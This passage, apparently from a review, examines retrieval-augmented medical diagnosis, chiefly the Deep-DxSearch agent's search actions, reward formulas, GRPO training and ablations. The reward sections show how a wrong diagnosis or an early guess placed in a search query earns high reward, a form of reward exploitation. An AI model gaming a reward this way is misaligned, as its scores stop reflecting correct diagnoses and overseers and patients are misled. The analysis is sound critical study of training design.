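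Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models have already learned most of what is in the usual corpora, so retrieved passages add little, while irrelevant ones can still cause errors.

Much of the same pattern could appear even if strong and weak models used retrieved passages equally well. Suppose that retrieval corrects 20% of the answers that any model would have got wrong and spoils 8% of those that it would have got right. A model that scores 55% from memory gains 0.20 × 45 − 0.08 × 55 = 4.6 points. A model that scores 85% loses 3.8 points, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. A loss like GPT-5.4's therefore doesn't prove that strong models handle evidence badly.

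Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar trend with CORA, a dermatology system that searches up to three times. On 2,207 multiple-choice questions, retrieval added 8.6 points for Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, and 0.3 for GPT-5, which already scored 92.7%. They also wrote 998 open-ended questions from case reports published after all five models had finished training, and ran the comparison on 437 of them. On those 437, Gemma 3 gained 22.7 points and GPT-5 gained 3.4 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.8).

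The case reports that CORA searched dated from 2004 to 2024, so the help came from older cases, and the larger gains on recent cases don't show that retrieval supplies knowledge too new for the models to have learned. The gains may have been larger partly because the recent cases had no answer options and left more room for improvement. All of these gains are probably higher than a user would see, because the comparison included only the questions for which CORA had judged its evidence sufficient, fewer than half of the total.

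A weak model doesn't always benefit either. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found no significant gain from retrieval for a 4-billion-parameter model, with or without medical adaptation. The corpus was a set of explanations of exam answers, which may have been too broad to help.

### Information that the model could not have learned

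Kim and colleagues do not conclude that strong models can do without retrieval. Benchmarks rarely test new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's earlier records, which are the main reasons for using retrieval in medicine. Even a strong model can't recall a protocol it never saw in training.

Models do have gaps of this kind. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question included the current recommendation and an outdated one among its options. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. The models did gradually worse on more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date their training data ended. Adding search tools changed the results by only −3.15% to +14.14%.

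Models can misapply an updated guideline even when they don't have to search for it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. Across 1,709 revisions, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change 98.0% of the time and gave a clinically correct answer 91.6% of the time, but fully incorporated the new recommendation only 77.9% of the time. Common errors included leaving out an important condition and applying the recommendation to the wrong group of patients.

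The smaller Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 58.5% of the revisions. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence raised this by 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Incomplete answers are not always harmful, but two clinicians judged 61 of 144 sampled incomplete answers to be clinically incorrect. Only 177 of the revisions concerned diagnosis, so the study mainly shows how well models apply new advice about treatment and care.

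There is less evidence on local protocols. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its corpus contained a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries, yet retrieval slightly lowered the overall quality of its answers, possibly because the system had room for only three passages, which might contain only part of a multi-step procedure. On individual questions, however, retrieval was decisive when the corpus held a local protocol or drug dose that the model lacked.

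An average over many questions can hide this benefit, because most of them may not need retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest systems that search only when the model needs outside information, though they acknowledge this need is hard to predict. They did not test searches of a patient's earlier records. Their dermatology test put the consultation note in the prompt and searched only general reference material.

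### Can doctors check the answers?

Retrieval could be worthwhile even without improving accuracy if it let doctors check an answer against its sources. Kim and colleagues cite United States Food and Drug Administration guidance that clinicians should be able to review the basis for certain software recommendations themselves. Citations make this easier, but current models don't cite reliably enough for a doctor to assume that a cited claim has support. Even with enhanced RAG, 36.3% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited on the JAMA cases were irrelevant. In the original 200 questions, some of the models' references could not be found.

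Exact quotations should be easier to check than references to whole papers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quote. The best models' quotes fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%.

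For most of those unsupported claims, Claude Opus 5 had read the necessary evidence but quoted too little of it. When the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had read, they found quotes that raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. With only the model's own quotes, a doctor would still have to open the guideline to check the rest of a claim. This problem seems easier to fix than missing evidence, since software could look for a better quote after the model has answered.

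Whether an answer's citations support it gives some indication of whether the answer is right. In a second part of their study, Chanda and colleagues showed 46 physicians CORA's answers to multiple-choice questions and asked whether each cited passage supported the answer. When most of the physicians rating a question found at least one supporting passage, CORA was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise.

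Retrieved text can make a diagnosis worse when it appears to support a wrong answer. In some cases, a physician first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from CORA. Physicians who found none of the citations supportive kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA's answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more willing both to accept a citation and to change their minds. Still, in 15 cases physicians gave up a correct answer after reading the cited text and judging that it supported the wrong one, so checking the source did not protect them from the error.

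## How does an agent learn to search for a diagnosis?

A retrieval agent decides for itself what to search for and when, whereas researchers made those choices in most of the studies above. Zheng and colleagues argue that no one could reliably write out the right choices for the agent to copy, because even an expert struggles to identify the best next query as results accumulate. Deep-DxSearch therefore learns to search by trial and reward.

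### Five actions

The agent works through a case by writing one action at a time. The table lists the limits from the instructions in the paper's first version (August 2025), which allow at most six retrieval calls per case.

| Action | What the agent writes | What the software returns | Limit per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | Its assessment of the evidence so far | Nothing | Required between other actions |
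| Lookup | Up to ten disease names | Common symptoms of each disease | One call |
| Match | A list of symptoms | Similar past patients, with their diagnoses | Three calls |
| Search | Up to three questions for one source | Passages from PubMed, Wikipedia or textbooks | Two calls |
| Diagnose | Up to five diseases | Nothing, and the run ends | One |

The three retrieval actions search different parts of the corpus, which in the revised version contain more than 16,000 disease profiles, more than 150,000 patient records and more than 27 million documents. The agent cannot question the patient or order tests, so it can only gather more information about medicine and other patients.

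Lookup uses BM25, a keyword-matching method, to find the disease name closest to the one the agent wrote. If nothing is close enough, it returns "no reference".

Match uses embeddings instead. For each symptom in the query, the software finds the most similar symptom in a past patient's record, then averages the similarity scores. Suppose the agent enters darkened skin, salt craving and dizziness on standing, and the closest symptoms in one record score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. That patient's similarity is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.67. Extra symptoms in the past patient's record don't lower the score. The results depend heavily on which symptoms the agent enters, because a symptom that nearly every patient has, such as tiredness, raises most scores by a similar amount and does little to pick out the right patients.

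When the agent finishes writing a request, the software pauses the agent, runs the request and adds the result to the text. The agent then continues from this text, which contains the instructions, the patient's symptoms, and every earlier action and result. A second language model shortens results that are too long to fit. To save time in training, Zheng and colleagues let the model keep writing after its request, then cut everything after the request. This also removes any search results the model made up.

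### A run on one case

Suppose the agent is diagnosing the woman with Addison's disease. It reasons that tiredness and weight loss could fit depression, an overactive thyroid or Addison's disease, and looks up all three. It then searches for patients with tiredness, weight loss and dizziness. The software returns patients with depression, anaemia and cancer, since many diseases cause those symptoms.

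The agent has read in the disease profile that Addison's disease can darken the skin. It replaces tiredness and weight loss with darkened skin and salt craving, and matches again. This time, one of the patients returned had Addison's disease. The agent then searches the textbooks for "Addison's disease low sodium high potassium", reads that a lack of adrenal hormones explains both results, and puts Addison's disease first in its answer.

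The instructions suggest several ways to revise a match query. The agent can use different medical terms or take symptoms from the patients it has already retrieved. It can also add typical symptoms of a suspected disease, possible complications, or signs of an earlier or later stage, even though the patient may not have them.

This could make a wrong diagnosis look better supported than it is. If the agent adds typical signs of Addison's disease to its query, it will tend to retrieve patients with Addison's disease whether or not the woman has it. In training, a wrong guess earns no reward for the match, but there is no such check with a new patient. A doctor should therefore not treat the retrieved patients as independent confirmation of the diagnosis.

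### How the reward adds up

After each training run, the program that calculates the reward first checks the format. It sets the reward to zero, however good the answer is, if the diagnosis is missing, a request is unfinished or the agent made too many match calls.

The matching reward is 0.5 for a hit minus 0.1 for each match call, so another call is worth making only if it has more than a one-in-five chance of producing the first hit. Over many cases, the agent has to learn when its results are good enough to stop.

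A diversity factor in the reward requires the agent to change at least two symptoms between match calls. If the agent doesn't, it gets no matching reward and, under the first version's formulas, no reward for the diagnosis either.

The search reward depends on how well the diseases named in the agent's search queries match the correct diagnosis. It is the cube root of the fraction of tokens in the correct diagnosis that appear in those names, so partial matches earn generous credit. Matching one token in eight earns 0.5, and matching half earns about 0.79.

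The diagnosis reward is 0.2 + 0.6 × similarity + the matching reward, where similarity measures how many tokens the answer shares with the correct diagnosis. In the last stage of training, the total is

0.3 × search reward + 0.3 × matching reward + 0.4 × diagnosis reward,

and the program raises any negative total to 0 and lowers any total above 1 to 1.

Suppose the agent makes two match calls, one of which finds a patient with Addison's disease, but then searches for Cushing's disease and gives that as its answer. Cushing's disease involves too much of the hormone cortisol and Addison's too little, but if the program counts each word as one token, "Cushing's disease" still matches half of "Addison's disease".

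- The matching reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.
- The search reward is the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79.
- The diagnosis reward is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.
- The total is 0.3 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

An agent that made the same match calls, searched for Addison's disease and answered correctly would earn 0.83, so the wrong answer gets more than three-quarters of the reward for the right one. "Primary adrenal insufficiency" is also correct, but it would get no credit for similarity because it shares no words with "Addison's disease". Zheng and colleagues give partial credit only in training, and in the revised version they score test answers as right or wrong.

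The matching reward also counts twice, once on its own and once within the diagnosis reward. Combining the formulas gives

total = 0.08 + 0.24 × similarity + 0.3 × search reward + 0.7 × matching reward.

At this stage, the agent gets more direct reward for finding a patient with the disease than for naming the disease. A hit among the retrieved patients adds 0.35 to the total, while changing a completely wrong answer to a completely right one adds 0.24. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it is closer to top-5 accuracy than to top-1.

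### From rewards to new weights

Zheng and colleagues train the agent with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same case. Each attempt gets a score called the advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are).

The table shows four invented attempts at the woman's case, with the rewards they would earn in the last stage of training. The rewards have an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.32.

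| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two match calls with a hit, then a search for Addison's disease and the correct answer | 0.83 | +1.20 |
| Two match calls with a hit, then a search for Cushing's disease and that answer | 0.65 | +0.63 |
| Correct answer from memory, with no retrieval | 0.32 | −0.41 |
| Correct answer, with a formatting error | 0.00 | −1.42 |

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here, it would discourage a correct answer from memory and encourage a wrong one that followed a successful match. The reward therefore strongly favors tool use, even on cases the model could already solve without tools.

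Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useless query in a good attempt also becomes more likely. Such mistakes should mostly cancel out over many cases. In the first version, Zheng and colleagues trained for 800 steps of 256 cases each. To limit how far training could change the model's behaviour, they added a penalty that grows as its token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy.

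With GRPO, an agent learns nothing from a case if every attempt gets the same reward. When the only reward is for a correct final answer, this happens whenever all the attempts are wrong, as they may be for a rare disease. Process rewards can still differ between wrong attempts. If one of four wrong attempts retrieved a patient with the right disease, training can reinforce the query that found that patient.

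GRPO works with any numerical reward. Gu, Zhou and colleagues observe that current uses of it mainly reward correctness, which they consider a poor fit for high-stakes fields with several goals. Deep-DxSearch adds rewards for retrieval, but these also depend on the correct diagnosis.

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues skipped that step because their base models could already follow instructions. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that was trained further to produce the released 7-billion-parameter agent, according to the model card from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU).

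### Training in four stages

When Zheng and colleagues trained the model on all the rewards at once, it optimised for one and tended to ignore the others. Changing the weights on the rewards didn't fix this, so the team emphasised one reward at a time and combined them more evenly only at the end.

The table shows the weights at each stage and the reward for two of the attempts above.

| Stage | Weight on search, matching and diagnosis | Correct answer from memory | Cushing's disease after a hit |
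| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

Even in the third stage, where the diagnosis reward has almost all the weight, the wrong answer gets a slightly higher total reward than the correct answer from memory. Both have a diagnosis reward of 0.8, because the hit offsets the wrong answer's mistake. The difference comes from the other two rewards.

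In the second stage, an attempt that makes match calls but gets no hit scores zero, whether it makes one call or three, because the penalty cancels any points it could otherwise get. The agent can therefore learn which queries find the right patients, but it has little reason to give up early on a search that isn't working.

In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues report that final answers improved more in the second stage than in the third, which gave most of the weight to the diagnosis itself. They take this as proof that staged training and guidance on the process work. The result does suggest that learning to find similar patients improves diagnosis, but the order of the stages could also explain it, because the model had already improved by the third stage and had less left to gain. Training another copy with those two stages swapped would help separate the explanations.

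### Guidance on method, or more supervision?

On the *Deep-DxSearch* project web page, Zheng, Sun and colleagues say they aim to supervise how the model combines retrieval and reasoning. Some parts of the reward do this without using the correct diagnosis. The format check, the penalty for each match call and the diversity factor all favour an orderly and efficient search.

The larger process rewards use the correct diagnosis to score the full agent's retrieved patients and search queries. The full agent therefore gets more information from each labelled case than a target-only agent does. If the full agent diagnoses better, this extra supervision may be part of the reason, along with any improvement in its method.

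The search reward is the clearest example because it doesn't depend on what the search returns. For a patient with Addison's disease, an agent can earn the full search reward by including the disease's name in a query, even if every passage it gets back is useless. In effect, this rewards an early guess at the diagnosis, which can teach the model to associate darkened skin and salt craving with Addison's disease, much as supervised fine-tuning would.

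No part of the reward measures whether the agent's reasoning is sound or whether its answer follows from what it retrieved. An agent that retrieved the right patient's record, ignored it and answered correctly from memory would get the same reward as one that used the record.

Training may both teach the model to search better and add medical knowledge to its weights. Running the trained model without its corpus can partly separate these effects. The example code on SJTU's model card runs it this way, with a list of symptoms and no search tools.

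## How much of a trained agent's gain comes from retrieval, and how much from training?

Deep-DxSearch has both a corpus and extra training, so either could explain its lead over an ordinary model. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues tested the same base model three ways: without the corpus, with the corpus and instructions but no extra training, and with the corpus after full training. Comparing the scores gives a rough estimate of how much retrieval and training each add.

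### One base model, three conditions

The base model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model with 14 billion parameters. The in-distribution test has six sets totaling 1,000 cases, half of common diseases and half of rare ones. MIMIC-C and MIMIC-R contain the common and rare cases from the MIMIC-IV hospital database. PMC-Patients and RareArena come from published case reports, MedDialog from online consultations, and RareBench from existing rare-disease collections. The table gives top-1 accuracy, and differences were calculated before rounding.

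| Test set | Direct inference | Prompted retrieval | Trained agent | Gain from adding retrieval | Further gain from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-C | 8.8% | 13.2% | 35.2% | +4.4 | +22.0 |
| PMC-Patients | 17.7% | 24.4% | 40.3% | +6.7 | +15.9 |
| MedDialog | 17.9% | 24.7% | 48.8% | +6.8 | +24.1 |
| MIMIC-R | 7.9% | 16.5% | 52.1% | +8.6 | +35.6 |
| RareArena | 6.5% | 10.1% | 28.1% | +3.6 | +18.1 |
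| RareBench | 18.1% | 34.7% | 70.5% | +16.6 | +35.8 |
| Mean of the six | 12.8% | 20.6% | 45.8% | +7.8 | +25.2 |

About a quarter of the total 33-point gain appears when the untrained model gets the corpus, and the rest appears after training. The gain in top-5 accuracy splits in nearly the same way. Accuracy rises from 22.3% to 31.1% with the corpus, then to 56.9% after training.

Smaller base models show a similar pattern. On MedDialog, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.0% from memory, 19.6% with prompted retrieval and 49.3% after training. In the revised version of the paper, the trained agent beat both untrained conditions with every base model, including Llama-3.1-8B.

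Training also nearly closed the gap between the two Qwen models. Without retrieval, the 14B model was about twice as accurate as the 7B model on MedDialog, but after training they scored almost the same on it. Their averages after training over all six datasets were 45.8% and 44.4%. The trained agents seem to depend mostly on training and the corpus, and less on what the base model already knew. The base model still matters, since the agent built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 36.6%.

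GPT-4o is more capable than Qwen, but it gained no more from the corpus when it was only prompted to search. It averaged 16.2% from memory and 23.6% with the same search tools, a gain of 7.4 points, and did slightly worse with the tools on RareArena. Qwen's limitations alone therefore don't explain the small gain from prompted retrieval.

Neither gain measures only the effect named in its column heading. The direct-inference prompt called for up to five disease names without explanation, while the retrieval prompt included instructions to reason between actions, so some of the 7.8 points may come from that reasoning. In Sultana and colleagues' exam test, written reasoning alone helped about as much as textbook passages did. Giving Qwen the reasoning instructions without the corpus would show how much of the 7.8 points comes from retrieval.

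Some of the 25.2 points from training may come from learning to follow the required format, because an untrained model can be marked wrong for presenting a correct answer badly. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), a study of agents that choose which examinations to order, controls for this with a model fine-tuned on a small subset of cases to learn the output format, without reinforcement learning. Comparing the finished agent with that model excludes most of the gain from learning the format.

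### Cases from unfamiliar sources

Zheng and colleagues also tested the 14B model on their two out-of-distribution collections: Mendeley, which covers 85 diseases, and Xinhua-Rare, which contains rare-disease cases from a Shanghai hospital. Mean top-1 accuracy across the two collections was about 21.1% from memory, 27.1% with prompted retrieval and 33.1% after training.

Retrieval therefore added about 6 points, close to its in-distribution gain of 8. The gain from training fell from 25 points to 6.

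One explanation is that much of what the model learned was specific to the training sources, such as a hospital's mix of diseases or its wording, and would not help at another hospital. For example, if a hospital always records "adrenal insufficiency" and never "Addison's disease", a model that learns to use the same term can score better there without diagnosing more accurately.

But the drop could also happen if the agent had learned a general search skill. The unfamiliar cases list fewer symptoms, averaging 5.0 in Mendeley and 4.2 in Xinhua-Rare, compared with 6.1 to 11.9 in the training sources. An agent that has learned to choose the most informative symptoms for its query has few to choose from when a case lists only four.

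The agent's searches improved during training, with Hit@20 rising from 25.8% to 60.4%. Better search skill may not be the only cause, because a model that has learned more about a disease can also put more of its typical symptoms into a query.

Training added 24 points on MedDialog, a gain that is hard to explain by the agent having seen the same diagnoses in training. Zheng and colleagues count 3,038 diseases among the 3,206 MedDialog cases, so few test patients can share a diagnosis with a training patient from that source. The agent may have learned to find similar patients among the 6,414 other MedDialog cases in its patient database. MIMIC-R has only 710 diseases among 2,184 cases, so learning that hospital's diagnoses could explain more of the 36-point gain there. Most likely, the agent learned both to search and to recognise its sources' diagnoses, in proportions that differ by source.

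The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the first version reports different scores for the 14B agent on the same two unfamiliar sets. The agent scores 31.1% and 35.1% in the comparison of the three conditions, but 51.3% and 45.2% in the comparison with other diagnostic systems. The untrained model averages 27.1%, so the gain from training would be 6 points using the lower scores and 21 using the higher ones. The larger figure may mix two different test set-ups, though, and the untrained model might also have scored higher under the second one.

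The revised version reports that the trained agent's lead over prompted retrieval fell substantially, from 29.7% on in-distribution cases to 9.7% on out-of-distribution cases, apparently in percentage points. With Baichuan-M2, a medically adapted model, accuracy on Xinhua-Rare was 27.6% from memory, 35.8% with prompted retrieval and 39.3% after training, so retrieval added 8.2 points and training added 3.5. A hospital that was not among the training sources should therefore expect much less from the training than the in-distribution results suggest.

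### How much can fine-tuning achieve?

Comparing the agent with untrained models can't show whether its style of training works better than other kinds, because almost any training on thousands of similar cases might help. The revised version therefore adds supervised fine-tuning without retrieval as a control.

Fine-tuning raised MedGemma's accuracy on MIMIC-R from 16.4% to 42.3% without any searching. This 25.9-point gain is about the same as the average gain from training the 14B agent, so much of the agent's in-distribution gain could come from learning from labelled cases, which doesn't require a retrieval agent.

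The agents built on the two Qwen models scored about 52% on MIMIC-R, 36 points above the untrained MedGemma but only 10 above the fine-tuned one. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it shows why a reader should compare a trained agent with a fine-tuned model as well as with untrained ones.

*TrustMed-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for clinical diagnosis, shows a similar effect with the base model held fixed. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 18.4% on the cases the study classes as solvable. Fine-tuning raised this to 27.9%, a gain of 9.5 points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 10.9). Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the fine-tuned model's score to 40.0%. Fine-tuning supplied almost half of the total gain of 21.6 points, so attributing the whole difference between the first and last scores to reinforcement learning would overstate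 its effect.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, fine-tuning worked poorly on unfamiliar cases. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Xinhua-Rare from 17.5% to 9.6%. The researchers attribute such losses to overfitting, meaning that the model learned details of its training cases that don't hold elsewhere. They report that the trained agents kept their accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

This is the best argument for training an agent instead of fine-tuning a model, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the difference. Unlike the fine-tuned model, the agent learned by reward and can also search when it meets a new patient. Retrieved text might have protected the fine-tuned model as well. Zheng and colleagues could test this by fine-tuning a model on cases that include retrieved patients and passages, then giving it the same kind of material at test time.

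The Xinhua-Rare result can't yet be treated as a clean test of generalisation, because Zheng and colleagues don't state which records each system used. The first version of the paper lists Xinhua-Rare as one source of the searchable patient database, and the revised version says that fine-tuning used cases from the patient database. If those cases included Xinhua records, Llama-3.1-8B became worse at diagnosing Xinhua patients after training on other patients from the same hospital, so unfamiliarity with the hospital can't explain the fall. If fine-tuning left those records out but the agent could search them, the agent had information from the hospital that the fine-tuned model lacked.

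### The condition that nobody tested

Adding retrieval to the untrained model raised its score by 8 points, and training the model that already had retrieval raised it by another 25. This split depends on the order of the steps, so the 8 points don't show how much retrieval adds to a trained model. To measure that, the researchers would also need a model trained by the same reinforcement learning without retrieval.

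The table shows the four combinations for Qwen2.5-14B, with mean top-1 accuracy over the six in-distribution sets.

| | No retrieval | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 12.8% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | Not measured | 45.8% |

Any value in the empty cell fits the other three, and each implies a different account of why the agent works.

| If the missing score were | Training alone would add | Retrieval would add to the trained model |
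| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 2 points | 31 points |
| 38% | 25 points | 8 points |
| 45% | 32 points | 1 point |

If the missing score were 15%, training would be nearly useless without the corpus, and the agent would mainly have learned to search. If it were 38%, the gain from retrieval would not depend on training, nor the gain from training on retrieval. If it were 45%, the model would have learned nearly everything it needed from the training cases, and a hospital could remove the corpus with little loss of accuracy.

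The total gain is 33 points in all three cases. When retrieval and training help each other, part of the gain comes from combining them, and no calculation from the three known scores can divide that part between them. So a statement such as "training accounts for three-quarters of the improvement" is misleading, even though its arithmetic is correct.

The estimated effect of a component can depend on which other components remain. In *Dr. Assistant* (2026), a study of a model trained to question patients, removing supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score for identifying diagnoses by only 0.84%, while removing reinforcement learning lowered it by 29.00%. Fine-tuning may still be useful on its own, because removing it would have little effect if the remaining reinforcement learning teaches much of the same material. The ranking reversed on a satisfaction score, which fell by 18.82%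 without fine-tuning and 6.80% without reinforcement learning.

For Deep-DxSearch, the fine-tuning results suggest that the missing score would be well above 12.8%, since MedGemma improved greatly without retrieval. But fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute for reinforcement learning without retrieval, because it gives the model the correct diagnosis for every case. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model produces itself, so without retrieval it might teach fewer new diagnoses. A score between the extremes seems most likely, with both training and retrieval contributing substantially, but this is a guess.

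### Do the ablations fill the gap?

An ablation removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. The last row of the first version's ablation seems at first to be the missing condition, the trained model with no corpus. The row is labelled as the system without its patient record database, and it comes after the researchers have removed the other parts of the corpus. Its scores are 15.58% for common diseases and 10.83% for rare ones.

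The last row of the ablation is the untrained 14B model without retrieval, which was already in the table of four combinations. Averaging that model's direct-inference scores, weighted by the number of test cases in each set, gives exactly the row's 15.58% and 10.83%. Zheng and colleagues also describe the ablation as moving from the full system to the vanilla model.

A smaller problem is that the ablation's scores for the full system don't match the agent's main results. The ablation gives 47.04% for common diseases and 55.20% for rare ones, but the same weighted average of the main results gives 43.04% and 50.20%. The differences are exactly 4.00 and 5.00 points, while the top-5 score for rare diseases matches to two decimal places, so this looks more like a copying error than a second run of the experiment. Using the ablation to calculate the total gain would overstate it by four or five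 points.

The revised version removes the rewards one at a time, ending with the reward for a correct diagnosis. With no rewards left to train on, the model still has its corpus, so this again tests retrieval without training. The revised version also removes parts of the corpus in turn, and performance drops most without the patient records. These removals show how useful each source is, but not how well a model would do if it had trained without any of them.

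Switching off the finished agent's search tools would be an easier experiment, but it could underestimate what training without retrieval would achieve. An agent trained with search tools may not have learned the facts it could look up, and it may handle a case badly without those tools.

Training with retrieval may move parts of the corpus into the model's weights. *Search-R1* prevents one way this can happen by excluding retrieved text from the calculation that updates the weights. The training formula in the first version of Zheng and colleagues' paper shows no such exclusion. If their software has none either, successful attempts would also train the agent to reproduce the patient records it fetched, somewhat as fine-tuning on those records would. The agent would retain that learning even if its search tools were switched off at test time.

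*Search-R1* also includes the condition missing from Deep-DxSearch, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason and answer without a search engine. This model was trained on the same data as the search agent. The paper compares it with direct inference, prompted retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and the trained search agent, which covers all four combinations of training and retrieval. However, the tests use general-knowledge questions instead of medical cases.

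Zheng and colleagues could run the same control for diagnosis by training Qwen2.5-14B on the same cases, for the same number of steps, and letting it reason and diagnose but not search. They would have to drop the reward for finding similar patients, because the model would have no patient database. The fairest comparison is therefore with the target-only agent, which has the search tools but is rewarded only for the final diagnosis. Comparing the control with the full agent would mix the benefit of retrieval with the benefit of the extra rewards.

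## Does rewarding the search work better than rewarding only the answer?

An agent can learn to search even if it is rewarded only for its final answer. The usual example is *Search-R1*, which rewards only an exact match with the reference answer. Suppose the agent diagnoses the Addison's case correctly 60% of the time after searching for darkened skin and salt craving, but only 20% of the time after searching for tiredness. The first search leads to three times as much reward on average, so training makes the agent use it more often.

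A simple reward is also harder to exploit. Deep-DxSearch's combined reward gave a wrong diagnosis of Cushing's disease most of the credit that the right diagnosis would have earned, but an exact-match reward would give it none.

The main weakness of rewarding only the answer is that the model learns nothing from a case when all its attempts earn the same reward. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers 83% of the time. That falls to 34% when the chance is 5%, and to 8% when it is 1%, so most of the computation spent on very hard cases is wasted. Zheng and colleagues' diagnosis reward makes such ties less common by giving partial credit for similar disease names.

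An answer-only reward may also train an agent to repeat one fixed sequence of searches if that sequence works often enough, because the reward does little to encourage others. And if the model can often answer from memory, it may retrieve evidence and ignore it, since a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the model used the evidence.

### Deep-DxSearch with and without process rewards

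Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training a target-only agent alongside the full one. The table shows top-1 accuracy from the first version of their paper. It includes two scores for the full agent because, as noted earlier, its scores in the ablation and the main results differ.

| | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target-only agent | 30.36% | 33.06% |
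| Full agent, according to the ablation | 47.04% | 55.20% |
| Full agent, according to the main results | 43.04% | 50.20% |
| Advantage of process rewards, using the ablation | 16.68 points | 22.14 points |
| Advantage of process rewards, using the main results | 12.68 points | 17.14 points |

In the revised version, the average advantage is 13.7 points (P < 0.01). There, removing the reward for varied searches lowered scores by about 4 points, and also removing the rewards for finding evidence lowered them by another 6.6 points on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones. The total drops, about 11 and 15 points respectively, are close to the smaller estimates in the table. A supplementary table in the revision still lists the old figure of 22.14 for rare diseases. The smaller estimates seem more reliable, and they still show a large advantage.

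Extra training steps don't seem to explain the difference. In the first version, Zheng and colleagues tracked both agents for 800 steps and report using the same training parameters. But by the end of training, the full agent took more than 5.5 actions per case and the target-only agent about three, so the full agent probably saw more search results in the same number of steps.

The comparison also combines the effects of the process rewards and the four-stage training schedule. Training on all the rewards at once had worked less well, so the full agent's lead might have been smaller without the stages.

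They report no repeat runs with other random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the random choices in training. Two runs with the same reward can end with different accuracy, and a significance test on one pair of runs can't measure that variation. A gap of 11 points or more is probably too large to be caused by seeds alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

The target-only agent may also be a weak baseline. In the revised version, removing the diagnosis reward after the other rewards, which leaves the untrained model with its corpus, lowered scores by only a further 2 to 6 points. The first version's scores imply that target-only training improved the model by roughly 10 points or more. If the revised figure is right, the target-only agent had learned very little, and better settings might have helped it more than they would have helped the full agent.

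### What changed in the agent's searches

The full agent's Hit@20 rose from 25.8% to 60.4% during training, while the comparison agent's stayed flat, at 24.1% before and 23.3% after.

The higher Hit@20 shows that the process reward changed the agent's searches, but it is weak evidence that the change improved diagnosis. The process reward directly reinforces finding a patient with the right disease, so successful training should raise Hit@20.

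In a second, more informative test, Zheng and colleagues gave the agents retrieved material that included the correct diagnosis along with plausible alternatives. The full agent listed the correct disease among its first five answers in 71.1% of cases, compared with 45% for the comparison agent, which was up from 38.7% before training. The full agent had therefore become better at using evidence as well as finding it.

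It is unclear which model the full agent was compared with in these tests. The revised version and a figure in the first version call the comparison model the target-only agent, but a table caption in the first version describes it as a model trained with supervised fine-tuning. If the caption is right, the flat Hit@20 is not evidence about answer-only rewards.

The evidence on rigid habits is also limited, because it compares the fully trained agent with the untrained model, which was rigid before any reward. Before training, the agent followed one fixed sequence (lookup, match, search, diagnose) in 62.8% of common-disease cases and 40.1% of rare ones. After full training, it used 37 different sequences on common diseases, up from 22. The drop of about 4 points after removing the reward for varied searches is better evidence that variety helps.

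### Why the order of removal matters

In the first version, Zheng and colleagues removed the process rewards before removing parts of the corpus, so they tested each part of the corpus on an agent without the rewards that had taught it to search.

In an invented example, the full agent scores 50%, an agent without process rewards 35%, one without the patient database 33%, and one without either 30%.

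| Order of removal | Apparent effect of process rewards | Apparent effect of the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process rewards first | 15 points | 5 points |
| Database first | 3 points | 17 points |

Both orders use the same four scores and account for the same 20-point loss, but they suggest opposite conclusions about which part matters more. The database helps most when the agent has learned to search it, and rewarding the agent for finding similar patients helps little without a database of patients.

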